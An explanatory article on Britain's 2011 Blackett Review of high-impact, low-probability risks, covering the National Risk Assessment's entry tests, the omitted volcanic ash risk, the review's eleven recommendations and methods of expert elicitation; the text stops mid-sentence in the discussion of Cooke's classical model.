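# The 2011 Blackett Review of High-Impact, Low-Probability Risks

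## What is a high-impact, low-probability risk, and how did Britain assess national risks in 2010?

A high-impact, low-probability risk is a possible event that is unlikely in any one year but would do very great harm. Common examples are a catastrophic flood, a severe pandemic and a solar storm strong enough to bring down power grids. Governments find such risks hard to handle because money spent preparing for a rare event may never bring a benefit, and there is little past experience to help them judge how likely the event is. In autumn 2010 Sir John Beddington, Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), convened a panel of outside experts to consider how the government could minimise such strategic surprises. His staff wrote up the panel's discussions as the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012). Four of its eleven recommendations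 went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, which ran the system for ranking possible national emergencies.

The panel sorted risks by how much is known about them. Experts understand some risks reasonably well, although most other people would not think of them. The panel's example was a storm surge overtopping the Thames Barrier, the movable flood gates that protect London. Other risks have been identified but nobody understands them well, such as severe space weather, in which eruptions on the Sun can disrupt communications, electronics and power grids. Most experts, perhaps all of them, would struggle to identify a third group of risks, which tend to arise in the gaps between disciplines or outside all of them. Surprises also occur within a discipline. For example, geologists had not thought that an earthquake as large as the one that struck Japan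 in March 2011 was possible on that segment of the fault.

Likelihood plays no part in this sorting, and the panel gave no figure for how rare or how damaging an event must be to count. The government's own estimates do not always fit the low-probability label. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012) used the great solar storm of 1859 as its model for severe space weather and put the chance of such an event over the next five years between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, or roughly 1 to 13 per cent a year. Two later definitions are based on harm and set no upper limit on probability. A House of Lords committee, reporting in 2021 on what it called extreme risks, found no single accepted definition and settled on events that would cause widespread damage to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to that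 committee, suggested a threshold of thousands of deaths or tens of thousands of people harmed.

### The law, the assessment and the register

Emergency planning in Britain rests on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment anywhere in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes death, injury, homelessness and the loss of money, food, water, energy, communications, transport or health services. The duty to assess risk falls on local bodies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Chapter 4 Local responder risk assessment duty* (2012), the main ones, including the emergency services, local authorities and NHS bodies, must each assess the risks in their area and together maintain a Community Risk Register.

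The National Risk Assessment (NRA) existed partly so that organisations such as county fire services would not have to study pandemics and solar storms from scratch. The government began the NRA in 2005 and also used it to decide which emergency capabilities to build. At the time of the Blackett review, it was a confidential document that looked five years ahead, and officials revised it every year. Roger Hargreaves, who by 2020 ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the work, described the earlier practice in the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). He told the peers that there would be a meeting where "everyone would empty their brains of every conceivable horrible situation".

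The National Risk Register (NRR), first published in 2008, is the public version of the NRA. It is less detailed because officials merge scenarios into broad groups where the detail would reveal classified information about threats or weak points. They also left out some risks altogether. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) omitted a terrorist nuclear device from the published matrix, noting that such an attack had no historical precedent. The 2012 edition did include catastrophic terrorist attacks, and rated the likelihood of terrorists obtaining a working nuclear device as low but not negligible.

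In 2010 the government also drew up a separate National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a name that has since caused some confusion because it was later given to the NRA's successor. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials started from the NRA, extended its horizon to 20 years and added events overseas. The National Security Council then placed the most important risks in three tiers. The top tier contained terrorism, cyber attack, an international military crisis, and a major accident or natural hazard such as severe coastal flooding or an influenza pandemic. The NSRA informed that year's defence review. The Blackett panel instead examined the NRA, which served domestic emergency planners, for the Cabinet Office.

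The two assessments ran side by side until the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) combined them. Hargreaves told the Lords committee that they were combined because local planners have to deal with malicious and accidental risks together, and two registers with different methods made comparison harder. The combined edition looked only two years ahead, compared with five years for the NRA and 20 for the old NSRA. The UK Government (2025) now treats the NSRA as its single authoritative account of the most serious acute risks.

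For each type of risk in the 2012 register, a lead government department oversaw policy and coordinated the central response. That department also writes the risk assessment. Hargreaves (2023), in *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*, described how in the 2016 and 2019 rounds each department updated its risks, looked for new ones and gathered the evidence, and a senior official cleared the result on behalf of the secretary of state. This puts the judgement with people who know the subject, but a risk that falls between departments may have nobody to propose it, and the department that judges how serious a risk is may also have to find the money to prepare for it. The Cabinet Office had limited means of correcting these problems. The House of Lords committee noted that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not formally audit a department's preparedness.

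The GCSA is responsible for the quality of scientific evidence across government and can play a large part in a crisis. Beddington chaired the emergency science groups on the Icelandic volcano in April 2010 and on Fukushima in March 2011, as he recorded in the Government Office for Science's *GO-Science Annual Review 2010-11*. He was not responsible for the NRA, however. Sir Mark Walport, a later GCSA, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that his job was to ensure that relevant science advice went into the assessment, with the help of the chief scientific adviser in each department, but that he had no overall responsibility for the document (UK COVID-19 Inquiry, *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 21 June 2023*, 2023). In Beddington's time the GCSA's link to the NRA was even weaker. The Commons Science and Technology Committee considered his detachment from it a serious concern, according to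 the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). By 2016 the GCSA was clearing the whole assessment on scientific grounds before ministers agreed it.

### From proposal to matrix

An annex to the Blackett review describes the NRA process at the time. Each year, departments looked for new risks, reassessed existing ones, and wrote a reasonable worst case for each risk. This is the most severe version of the risk that planners consider plausible after excluding the most improbable versions, and it is used for planning, not as a forecast. The Cabinet Office expected departments to consult a range of experts, including their own chief scientific advisers and advisory committees.

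A scenario then had to pass four tests:

1. It met the Act's definition of an emergency.
2. It reached a minimum likelihood. Scenarios that officials deemed extremely unlikely went no further.
3. It reached a minimum impact, so that local responders could not manage it alone and existing resources would not cover it.
4. It added something to the assessment. This could be a new insight into the common consequences that government should plan for, or a high-impact risk on which somebody had to decide whether specific planning was necessary.

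Planners use the term "common consequences" for effects that different emergencies share. A large flood and a chemical attack, for example, both leave many people without a place to sleep, and planners can prepare for that once. Officials put suggestions that failed a test, and risks on which there was too little evidence, on a "risks under review" list, which they revisited each year. When the Cabinet Office published the 2012 register, the NRA contained about 80 types of scenario, and about 40 more were in reserve.

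Officials next scored each scenario for likelihood and impact and plotted it on a risk matrix, a grid with one score along each side. On the published matrix for natural hazards and accidents, the lowest likelihood band was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 over five years. The bands rose by a factor of ten at each step, up to a top band for anything more likely than 1 in 2. Terrorist and other malicious attacks had a separate matrix with a scale of plausibility, on the grounds that attackers' intentions cannot be counted the way floods can. The overall impact score was the mean of five scores, each from 0 to 5, for deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological effect.

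Both scales were logarithmic, so very different risks could fit on one grid. The House of Lords committee reported that each step on either scale of the 2019 edition stood for a factor of ten. If the same was true of this matrix, adding a risk's two scores gives the order of magnitude of its expected harm (likelihood multiplied by impact), up to a constant. A risk with impact 5 and likelihood 1 would then carry about the same expected harm as a risk that scores 3 on both. This equivalence is rough because the impact score averages several different things, but it helps in interpreting the four planning categories that the annex attaches to the matrix.

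| Place on the matrix | What planners did |
|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | Planned specifically for the risk |
| High impact, low probability | Considered a "more proportionate approach" with existing resources and mechanisms, and asked ministers to judge |
| Moderate impact and probability | Used the common consequences to inform general planning |
| Low impact | Left the risk to common-consequence planning |

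A rare but very severe risk therefore did not automatically get its own plan. In the 2010 register, the Cabinet Office also told local planners that putting great effort into very unlikely risks was probably not the best use of their time and resources, and that priority went to risks that were both relatively likely and serious.

### What the entry tests remove

Ministers could judge only the risks that reached the matrix, and the entry tests made it harder for the rarest risks to get there. Officials tested likelihood without regard to impact, so they excluded any scenario they thought extremely unlikely, however severe. A different test made provision for high-impact risks that needed a decision, but a scenario had to pass all four tests. Risks that people have named but barely understand were liable to fail for lack of evidence. Severe space weather, the panel's example, was missing from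 the 2010 register, and officials added it in the 2012 edition. Risks that experts struggle to identify were never tested, because the process began with a department writing a proposal. Officials could also remove a risk from the list, as they did in 2009 with the risk to aviation from natural disasters, Public Finance reported in *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*.

The annex gives no number for "extremely unlikely", but later rules disclosed by the Covid-19 Inquiry do. For the 2016 NRA, a hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years, which is also where the lowest band of the 2012 matrix began. For the 2019 combined assessment, the minimum was 1 in 100,000 in the next year. This is effectively the same threshold, since a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 1 in 20,000 over five years. The minimum was probably much the same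 when the Blackett panel met.

The 2019 rules also give reasons for keeping a risk off the main list and under review. These include a chance below 1 in 100,000 that the reasonable worst case will occur over the next one to two years, too little evidence to assess the risk, and an impact similar to that of a more likely risk. Beside "1 in 100,000", the rules print "0.00001 %", but the correct percentage is 0.001. The writer seems to have put a percentage sign after the decimal fraction, which turns the figure into 1 in 10 million. Officials almost certainly meant 1 in 100,000, which appears twice in the rules, though they applied it to one year in one place and to one to two years in the other.

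A likelihood floor of this kind can exclude a risk with a higher expected toll than one it includes. In a hypothetical case, one event has a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000 and would kill ten million people, while another has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and would kill a thousand. The first has an expected toll of 50 deaths a year and the second has an expected toll of ten, but only the second appears on the matrix.

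It is also doubtful that anyone can tell whether an unprecedented event falls above or below the line. If an event has not occurred in a given number of years, and its yearly chance is constant, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance is below about three divided by that number. A record of 1,000 years without the event would put the yearly chance below about 3 in 1,000, and it would take about 300,000 such years to put it below 1 in 100,000 from the record alone. Assessors must therefore also rely on models and expert judgement. The 2019 rules required anyone who wanted a hazard included to show evidence that its chance was at least 1 in 100,000, so a hazard that nobody had studied would be left out. Hilton similarly told the Lords committee that the NSRA did not capture high-uncertainty risks or high-impact, low-probability risks well.

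There is still a case for a minimum likelihood. Hargreaves told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that having one was in line with international practice, and that his staff were not writing a disaster film. He said a large meteor strike was "right at the cusp", and they left it out because of the limits on how far they could usefully assess it or plan for it. That answer mixes how likely an event is with whether government can do anabout it, and only likelihood belongs in a risk assessment. His better argument is that the assessment is mainly a guide to common consequences. Shelter arranged for people displaced by a flood will also serve people displaced by an unlisted event, as long as that event is no larger than the scenarios planners used for their numbers and not too different in kind.

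## Why was the review commissioned, and what did it recommend?

In April 2010, about six months before Beddington convened his panel, Britain faced an emergency that officials had taken off the NRA the year before. Eyjafjallajökull, an ice-capped volcano in southern Iceland, began to erupt explosively on 14 April, and the wind carried its ash over northern Europe. Volcanic ash can stop a jet engine, and the only guidance airlines had was to keep out of it, so British airspace closed the next day. Andrew Miller, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science and Technology Committee, said in a speech that the skies over the whole of the UK and many parts of Europe stayed shut for a week while engineers worked out how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through (Parallel Parliament, *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate*, 2011).

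IFSEC Global, a security industry trade publication, reported that the closure led to more than 100,000 cancelled flights, left around ten million people unable to travel, and cost the European Union €5 billion to €10 billion. The British economy lost hundreds of millions of pounds, according to the UK Parliament. Businesses had prepared little better than government. Half of the companies significantly affected by the closure had not listed such a risk beforehand, and those that had listed it had generally planned for a week at most. Officials classed the crisis as a "level 2" emergency, one level below catastrophic and the same as the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

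Another Icelandic volcano briefly disrupted flights over Scotland and northern England in May 2011. By then, more specific guidance and protocols were ready, which Miller credited to the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator. Engineers could have started that work before any eruption if someone in government had asked for it.

### How the risk came to be missing

The Commons committee found that officials had dropped the risk of aviation disruption from natural disasters in 2009 despite warnings from earth scientists. It is still unclear who made the decision or why. Miller told the Commons in September 2011 that he had found no one who admitted responsibility. He was certain that earth scientists would have gone straight to the minister if they had seen the change, but the NRA was confidential, so they could not see it. The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons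 Science and Technology Committee* (2010) illustrates this difficulty, saying that questions about how government obtained and used advice were mainly for government itself and for people with a clear view of its workings.

At a Royal Society meeting on 10 November 2010, Beddington offered an explanation that cited the volcano's 50-year quiet period and new patterns and frequency of air travel, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (2010). Neither reason is strong. Iceland has many volcanoes, so a long quiet period at one of them is weak evidence that the overall risk is low, and air travel had been growing for decades. But he did have a point about the historical record. Most past eruptions happened when there were few or no jets to disrupt, so a planner who looked only for past damage would have found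 very little.

Beddington's 2010 slides, *Science advice & risk management in government*, listed 30 potentially active volcanic systems in Iceland and 205 eruptions in the historical record. They gave an average of 25 eruptions a century, or one every four years, but 205 eruptions over the 1,100 years the slides cover is about 19 a century, or closer to one every five years. About nine in ten eruptions were at least partly explosive, the type that throws ash into the air.

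Most Icelandic eruptions do not send ash over Britain, so their frequency overstates the risk to aviation. The Department for Transport's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions* gives a more useful figure, a 20 per cent chance of an ash plume over northern Europe in any ten-year period. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 2 per cent a year, or 11 per cent over five years. On the likelihood scale of the 2012 register, 11 per cent falls in the second-highest band and is about 2,000 times the lower limit of the lowest band. If only one plume in a hundred closed British airspace for several days, the chance of such a closure would still have been about 20 times that limit.

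The likelihood threshold therefore does not explain the 2009 decision, unless officials badly misjudged the odds. The ash cloud was also a poor example of a low-probability event. Under the panel's categories, it belongs with the storm surge over the Thames Barrier, which specialists already understood. By November 2010 Beddington was asking where volcanoes belonged on the risk matrix. His slides listed three other Icelandic volcanoes, Katla, Laki and Grímsvötn, with a question mark beside each. Officials then added two kinds of eruption, ash-rich and gas-rich, to the 2012 register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition*.

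### The Commons inquiry

In July 2010, the Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into scientific advice in emergencies, using four case studies. Swine flu and the ash cloud were the most recent emergencies, and the response to both had depended heavily on scientific advice. Cyber attack and severe space weather had not yet caused an emergency in Britain, so the MPs could use them to examine how government prepared for new kinds of emergency. LSE's *Government's attitude to scientific advice is that it is something to reach* (2011) reports that the committee received more than 40 written submissions and heard 32 witnesses. Beddington was due to appear at the final session on 1 December 2010, according to UK Parliament's *MPs hear evidence on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2010).

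The committee reported on 2 March 2011. Its main complaint was that government tended to ask for scientific advice after an emergency had begun instead of using it to plan. The MPs cited the GCSA's detachment from the NRA as a serious example. Part of their evidence was the Transport Secretary's announcement, after severe weather in December 2010, that Beddington would look into the assumptions used to plan for future winters. Severe weather was already in the NRA, so the MPs inferred that Beddington had contributed little or nothing to the original assessment. They could not check this because they were not allowed to see the NRA.

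Beddington later confirmed the substance of the MPs' finding, telling the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in 2020 that the GCSA's part in national risk assessment was "really very minor" when he took the post. He said he "started to make fusses as various emergencies occurred", and that by the end of his five years his office was working closely with the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. He also said that things had changed after a couple of years, which would be around 2010, but the MPs' finding suggests that the change came later or had not gone far by then.

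The committee recommended that nobody sign off the National Risk Assessment (NRA) until the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) was satisfied that officials had properly considered every risk that called for scientific judgement. It also asked for an independent scientific committee to review the document, partly because neither Parliament nor the public could read it. The MPs wanted the government to identify, in advance and for every risk on the register, possible members of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the temporary panel of experts that advises ministers during a crisis. The government agreed to this last proposal.

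### Who asked for the review

The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned the Blackett review, according to Beddington's foreword and the GOV.UK page *High impact low probability risks* (2012). Treasury representatives also took part. In 2020 Beddington told the Lords committee that he had commissioned it himself. The two accounts are compatible, since the departments requested the review and he convened the experts.

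The review never mentions the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which would have been the obvious British example of a risk that experts knew about and planners had missed. The Government Office for Science did use the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines to explain how one hazard can worsen another, and the 1993 eruption of Galeras in Colombia to discuss how scientists weigh warning signs. The omission may simply reflect tact towards the Cabinet Office, which ran the National Risk Assessment and was one of the two departments that had asked for the review.

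Circumstantial evidence connects the ash cloud to the review. Beddington explained the missing ash risk at an evening meeting of the Royal Society, at about the time the Blackett panel started work. Two other speakers, Dougal Goodman and David Spiegelhalter, were on the panel. Goodman described how Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, makes its underwriting syndicates test whether they would survive a set of disaster scenarios. Beddington's slides included an alternative to the risk matrix, devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. The Lloyd's scenarios and Renn's scheme both appear in the finished review.

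But the ash cloud was only one of several surprises that Beddington covered in the same talk. He also discussed the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and a plot in October 2010 to send bombs by air freight. Goodman told the meeting that the Treasury had agreed since 2006 that all departments should keep risk registers that included high-impact, low-probability risks. The ash cloud also does little to explain the Ministry of Defence's interest. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Centre contributes to UK government planning* (2012) called the group a panel for "strategic shocks" and described its subject as black swan events, which are rare and damaging and seem predictable only in hindsight.

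The eruption and swine flu are best treated as background to the review. Swine flu killed fewer than 500 people in Britain, after officials had published a worst case of 65,000 deaths. Beddington came closest to giving a cause in his remark about making fusses, but he was talking about his office's role in the NRA and did not say that the emergencies led to the review.

### Three meetings and a text by officials

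Beddington had set up Blackett reviews so that government could put specific scientific or technical questions, mainly about security, to people in universities and industry. They are named after Patrick Blackett, the physicist who helped found operational research during the Second World War. A panel normally had 10 to 12 members, but this one had 13.

The review lists the members without their posts, but most were well known in their fields:

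- Trevor Maynard, Gordon Woo and Andrew Coburn worked on insurance and the modelling of catastrophes. Coburn also had a post at Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies.
- David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, was Cambridge's professor of the public understanding of risk. Philip Bond was a mathematician.
- Willy Aspinall specialised in volcanic risk and in turning experts' judgements into probabilities.
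- Patrick Godfrey and Scott Steedman were engineers.
- Judith Petts studied environmental risk and how the public responds to it, and Peter Taylor-Gooby studied social policy.
- Dougal Goodman, a visiting professor at Cranfield University's Risk Centre, David Ball and Richard Anderson worked on risk management.

The panel had strong expertise in natural hazards, engineering and insurance, where analysts can build models from records of past losses. It had no member known chiefly for work on infectious disease, although the government had put an influenza pandemic in the top tier of its national security risks that autumn. The panel could draw on other people's knowledge, and its question was about methods more than particular threats, but it still favoured earthquakes, storms and volcanoes as examples.

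The panel met three times over nine months. The earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident struck Japan on 11 March 2011, while the panel was at work and nine days after the Commons committee had reported. In the review, officials noted that the size of the earthquake had surprised geologists, and they used Fukushima to show how dependencies within a complex system can make an initial event much worse. In an annex, they argued that the plant's designers might have regarded such a high tsunami as inconceivable. But if the designers had admitted how little anyone knew about such rare events, officials argued, the possible consequences should have led them to build a plant that could withstand one anyway.

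A team of four at the Government Office for Science wrote the text from the discussions and material that members supplied, so readers cannot tell whether all 13 members supported every recommendation. The editing was also uneven. For example, a passage on mathematical methods of pooling scientific advice refers readers to annex 2, which describes the NRA, when the relevant discussion is in annex 3.

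The review carries two dates because of a gap between writing and publication. The panel's nine months ended around the summer of 2011. One footnote cites a web article of 1 June 2011, so officials were still working on the text in or after that month. They posted it on GOV.UK on 13 January 2012. By then the government had answered the Commons committee twice, the second time in June 2011, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to Scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011).

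### The eleven recommendations

Seven of the recommendations apply to all departments and agencies, and four to the Cabinet Office.

| No. | For | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All departments | Make greater use of outside experts to inform assumptions, judgements and analyses about risk |
| 2 | All departments | Continue to ensure the best balance of resources between high-impact, low-probability risks and other risks |
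| 3 | All departments | Improve warning systems so that they pick up early signs of these risks |
| 4 | All departments | Review the means of assessing whether measures to reduce risk are effective |
| 5 | All departments | Use probabilistic analysis, where it is available, to evaluate scenarios and inform decisions on significant risks |
| 6 | All departments | Strengthen the ways of reviewing risks, and include near misses |
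| 7 | All departments | Work more closely with behavioural scientists and experts in risk communication |
| 8 | Cabinet Office | Strengthen scrutiny of the NRA by scientific, analytical and technical experts |
| 9 | Cabinet Office | Encourage departments to keep a database of experts for the NRA risks they own |
| 10 | Cabinet Office | Encourage departments to consider supplementary approaches when they assess likelihood and impact |
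| 11 | Cabinet Office | Work with departments and experts to consider linked or compounding risks in contingency planning |

In the sixth recommendation, a near miss is an occasion when a serious risk almost materialised. In the eleventh, linked risks are separate harms with a common cause. The review's example is a weather pattern over Russia in the summer of 2010, which brought drought and forest fires there and contributed to floods in Pakistan. Compounding risks are hazards that add to each other's harm in one place, whether one leads to another or they coincide by chance. When Pinatubo erupted, for instance, a tropical storm soaked the ash on roofs, and more people died when the roofs collapsed.

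Several recommendations resemble what the MPs had proposed a few months earlier. The database of experts is close to their plan to identify SAGE members in advance, and both groups wanted more use of behavioural science. But the MPs wanted the GCSA to be able to hold up the NRA until he was satisfied with the science. The panel asked only that the Cabinet Office strengthen scrutiny by experts, and its recommendations do not mention the GCSA. This may be because Beddington had convened the panel and his staff wrote the text, which would have made it awkward to recommend more power for him. The panel's proposal was still weaker, because a department could ignore experts' comments it disliked.

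The fourth recommendation appears in the executive summary but not in the lists at the ends of the chapters, which contain only the other ten. The chapter on managing risk discusses exercises and a method of finding the point at which existing measures would fail, but the review never sets out how a department should judge whether its measures work. This is hard to judge for a rare risk, because a long period without a disaster is weak evidence that the measures work. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 has about a 95 per cent chance of not happening in the next ten years, whether or not anyone has prepared for it.

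A footnote to the tenth recommendation refers readers to pages 8 to 11 for examples of the supplementary approaches, but those pages contain part of the summary, the introduction and the chapter on identifying risks. The approaches the panel probably had in mind start on page 13, so the page numbers may come from an earlier draft. These approaches range from full probabilistic modelling to ways of grading the quality of evidence, and the panel did not rank them. A department could have complied with the recommendation by considering any of them, however briefly.

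The second recommendation is that government should "continue" to balance its resources well, which implies that it was already doing so. Beddington later doubted this, telling the Lords committee in 2020 that anyone who compared past spending with the ratings in the register would find a poor match. He also said that the review had implied a further recommendation, that government should compile a list of high-impact, low-probability events. His office had started one ad hoc, and he thought something more comprehensive would be very welcome.

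None of the eleven recommendations has a deadline or a measure of success, and the panel left government to assess each one in more detail. The panel also kept the basic design of the NRA. By contrast, *Preparing for High-impact, Low-probability Events*, a study of the ash crisis published the same month by the London think tank Chatham House, suggested that governments might need to reconsider systems that sort events into tiers and attach specific contingency measures to them. Its researchers preferred broad strategies that cover the full range of a country's capacities, with clear frameworks for making decisions in a crisis.

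If the panel's recommendations had been in force in 2009, the first and eighth would have been the most likely to keep volcanic ash in the National Risk Assessment, because a volcanologist reviewing the list would probably have objected to removing ash. This would have depended on officials showing reviewers the risks they had removed as well as those that remained. None of the eleven recommendations required officials to do this, or to record who had removed a risk and why.

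## How should government use outside experts when data are scarce?

Volcanic ash was an easy case for outside experts, because volcanologists already understood the risk. The panel also meant recommendations 1, 8 and 9 for harder cases, in which the specialists themselves might miss or dismiss a risk.

The Government Office for Science gave several reasons why specialists need challenging. Experts are often reluctant to consider scenarios outside their "comfort zones", and may reject evidence because it conflicts with current beliefs in their field. Few people want to defend an idea that their colleagues regard as too improbable. Some risks fall between disciplines, so nobody considers them part of their job. Organisations also sometimes ignore a problem because it looks too complex.

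Sir David Omand of King's College London described similar problems among intelligence analysts at the Royal Society meeting where Beddington explained why the ash risk was missing. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology, he warned of groupthink, of seeing what one expects to see, and of "perseveration", which means sticking to a theory long after the facts have undermined it. Adding more experts from the same field does little to prevent these errors, because specialists with the same training may well share a blind spot.

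### Mixed panels, red teams and surprising evidence

The panel's main remedy was to bring together people who think differently, including social scientists, engineers, doctors, lawyers and actuaries, and to encourage them to speak candidly. The review's best illustration is in a footnote to an annex. In the 1960s, public health scientists predicted that smokers would be safer if they switched to cigarettes with less tar and nicotine, as long as they did not smoke more cigarettes. Surveys found that they did not smoke more. But manufacturers had added ventilation holes, and smokers covered the holes and took more frequent puffs. A tobacco company's scientist could have seen, as the health scientists could not, that counting cigarettes was misleading. The example also shows a difficulty with using outside experts, since the person with the missing knowledge worked for a company with an interest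 in the answer.

The database of experts in recommendation 9 would help less with overlooked risks. Departments were to compile it from the risks they already owned in the NRA, so it would have no entry for a risk that nobody had proposed. Each department would also choose which experts challenged its assessments.

An organisation sets up a red team to look for weaknesses in its own systems. The idea comes from the armed forces, which use red teams to expose gaps in military readiness. A mixed panel can start from an open question about what might happen, but a red team has a target, such as a plan or an assessment, and tries to show how it would fail. For the NRA, a red team could have argued for including risks that officials had rejected or removed. The review covers red teaming in one short paragraph, with no example from government and no advice on who should choose the team or whether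 anyone must respond to its findings.

The panel also suggested questions to ask when surprising information arrives. How independent and reliable is each source? Is the information really surprising? Could the source be wrong? Do the reports contradict or confirm one another?

How much a second expert report should change an estimate depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose an assessor gives a hazard a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, then receives a report that is ten times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. The chance rises to about 1 per cent. A second report of the same quality raises it to about 9 per cent if its author worked independently, but leaves it at about 1 per cent if the author merely repeated the first report.

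These questions are flawed because they test only the new evidence. An expert who wants to dismiss an awkward report can always answer that the source might be wrong. It would be fairer to apply the same questions to the accepted view, and also to ask how much harm would follow if the report were true and nobody acted on it.

### The fear of being wrong

Even an expert who recognises a danger may be unwilling to say so. In an annex, the Government Office for Science attributed this to epistemic risk, the risk a scientist takes of being wrong when drawing a conclusion. Scientists fear for their reputations and, increasingly, fear being sued. In a footnote to the main text, the term instead means risk that comes from a lack of knowledge.

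A scientist testing for an effect can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or Type I error, is finding an effect that does not exist, such as warning of an eruption that never comes. A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to find an effect that does exist. Researchers in medicine and biology guard mainly against false positives. By convention, they report an effect only when results at least as striking would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter rule against false positives produces more false negatives.

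That convention suits a scientific journal, because a doubtful claim can wait for another experiment. But when an official is deciding whether to evacuate a town near a volcano, waiting for more evidence is a choice to leave people in their homes, the same choice the official would make if certain that the volcano was safe.

The two standards can differ greatly. Suppose an evacuation costs C and prevents all the harm, and an eruption without one would cost L. If the chance of an eruption is p, staying put has an expected cost of p × L, so evacuation is cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L. If L is 100 times C, the official should evacuate at any probability above 1 per cent. A volcanologist who says nothing until an eruption is more likely than not in practice raises that threshold to 50 per cent.

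The annex also cites the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that, ignoring the time and money it takes, a decision-maker can always expect to do at least as well by gathering more evidence. Near a restless volcano, however, the main drawback of gathering more evidence is the time it takes. Good later accepted that new evidence can look harmful to an onlooker who knows more than the investigator and can see that the investigator will misread it. The health scientists who relied on counts of cigarettes were in the investigator's position.

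The annex's main case is the 1993 eruption of Galeras in Colombia, where an unexpected explosion killed several scientists and a few tourists at the crater. Instruments had recorded a few tornillos, which are rare and poorly understood seismic signals, but the other usual signs of an eruption were absent. Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo, who both later joined the Blackett panel, analysed the decision to visit the crater with two colleagues. They used Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. They compared how a scientist visiting the crater and a more safety-conscious person could have judged the danger if they gave different but equally plausible weights to the tornillos and the missing signs.

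As an invented example, suppose both people start with a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion during the visit. The scientist thinks that, before an explosion, tornillos are twice as likely as at other times and the absence of other signs is half as likely, so the two cancel out and the estimate stays at 1 per cent. The cautious person thinks tornillos are ten times as likely before an explosion and the absence of other signs is 0.8 times as likely, which raises the estimate to about 7.5 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from their own assumptions, and there was too little experience of tornillos to show which assumptions were better.

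The annex suggests that anyone seeking probabilities for very rare events should get them from the "right" type of expert, meaning people without an acute aversion to epistemic risk. It leaves open whether this rule suits the NRA and how anyone would identify such people.

Galeras is a poor argument for the rule. According to the annex, some of the scientists who died there had tacitly accepted the risk that they were wrong to expect no eruption. They were bold in discounting a warning. An expert who does not mind being wrong may be as quick to dismiss a danger as to announce one. The annex also notes that some advisers, anxious to supply an answer under political pressure, give definitive advice on weak evidence. A department that selected for boldness would find it hard to exclude such people.

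A better remedy is for government to ask experts for probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. Scientists who have to say whether a volcano will erupt have good reason to keep quiet, because they can be plainly wrong. Estimating a 3 per cent chance commits them to much less and gives officials the figure they need for the calculation above. A single week without an eruption does not refute that estimate. Someone still has to check whether the scientists' probabilities are any good, which takes a record of many estimates.

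### Cooke's classical model

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into probabilities. The review cites Roger Cooke's version, the classical model, through a 2010 *Nature* article by Aspinall. Cooke is a mathematician at Delft University of Technology and the American research institute Resources for the Future. Aspinall had used the model in the mid-1990s during the volcanic crisis on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, when the authorities needed advice on warnings, travel restrictions and evacuation. According to Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method*, a group of volcanologists produced useful guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion.

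The review cites an article by Aspinall in support of creating a "suitably judicious consensus" among experts, but in that article he warned that forcing scientists to agree confuses consensus with certainty. Cooke's method allows experts to disagree about the volcano. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the experts agree beforehand on a procedure for combining their answers and accept the result.

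The analyst asks each expert two sets of questions. Target questions concern the unknown quantities the government cares about. Seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers, or will soon, and the experts do not. A good seed question might ask for a figure in an official report due out next month. For every question, the expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. The true value should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest number, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest.

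The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find that 5 per cent of the true values fall in the first interval, 45 per cent in each of the two middle ones and 5 per cent in the last. Here is how two hypothetical experts might do on ten seed questions:

| Where the true value falls | Expected out of ten | Expert A | Expert B |
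|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

To score an expert, the analyst measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones. If s is the observed share in an interval, p the expected share and N the number of questions, the measure is

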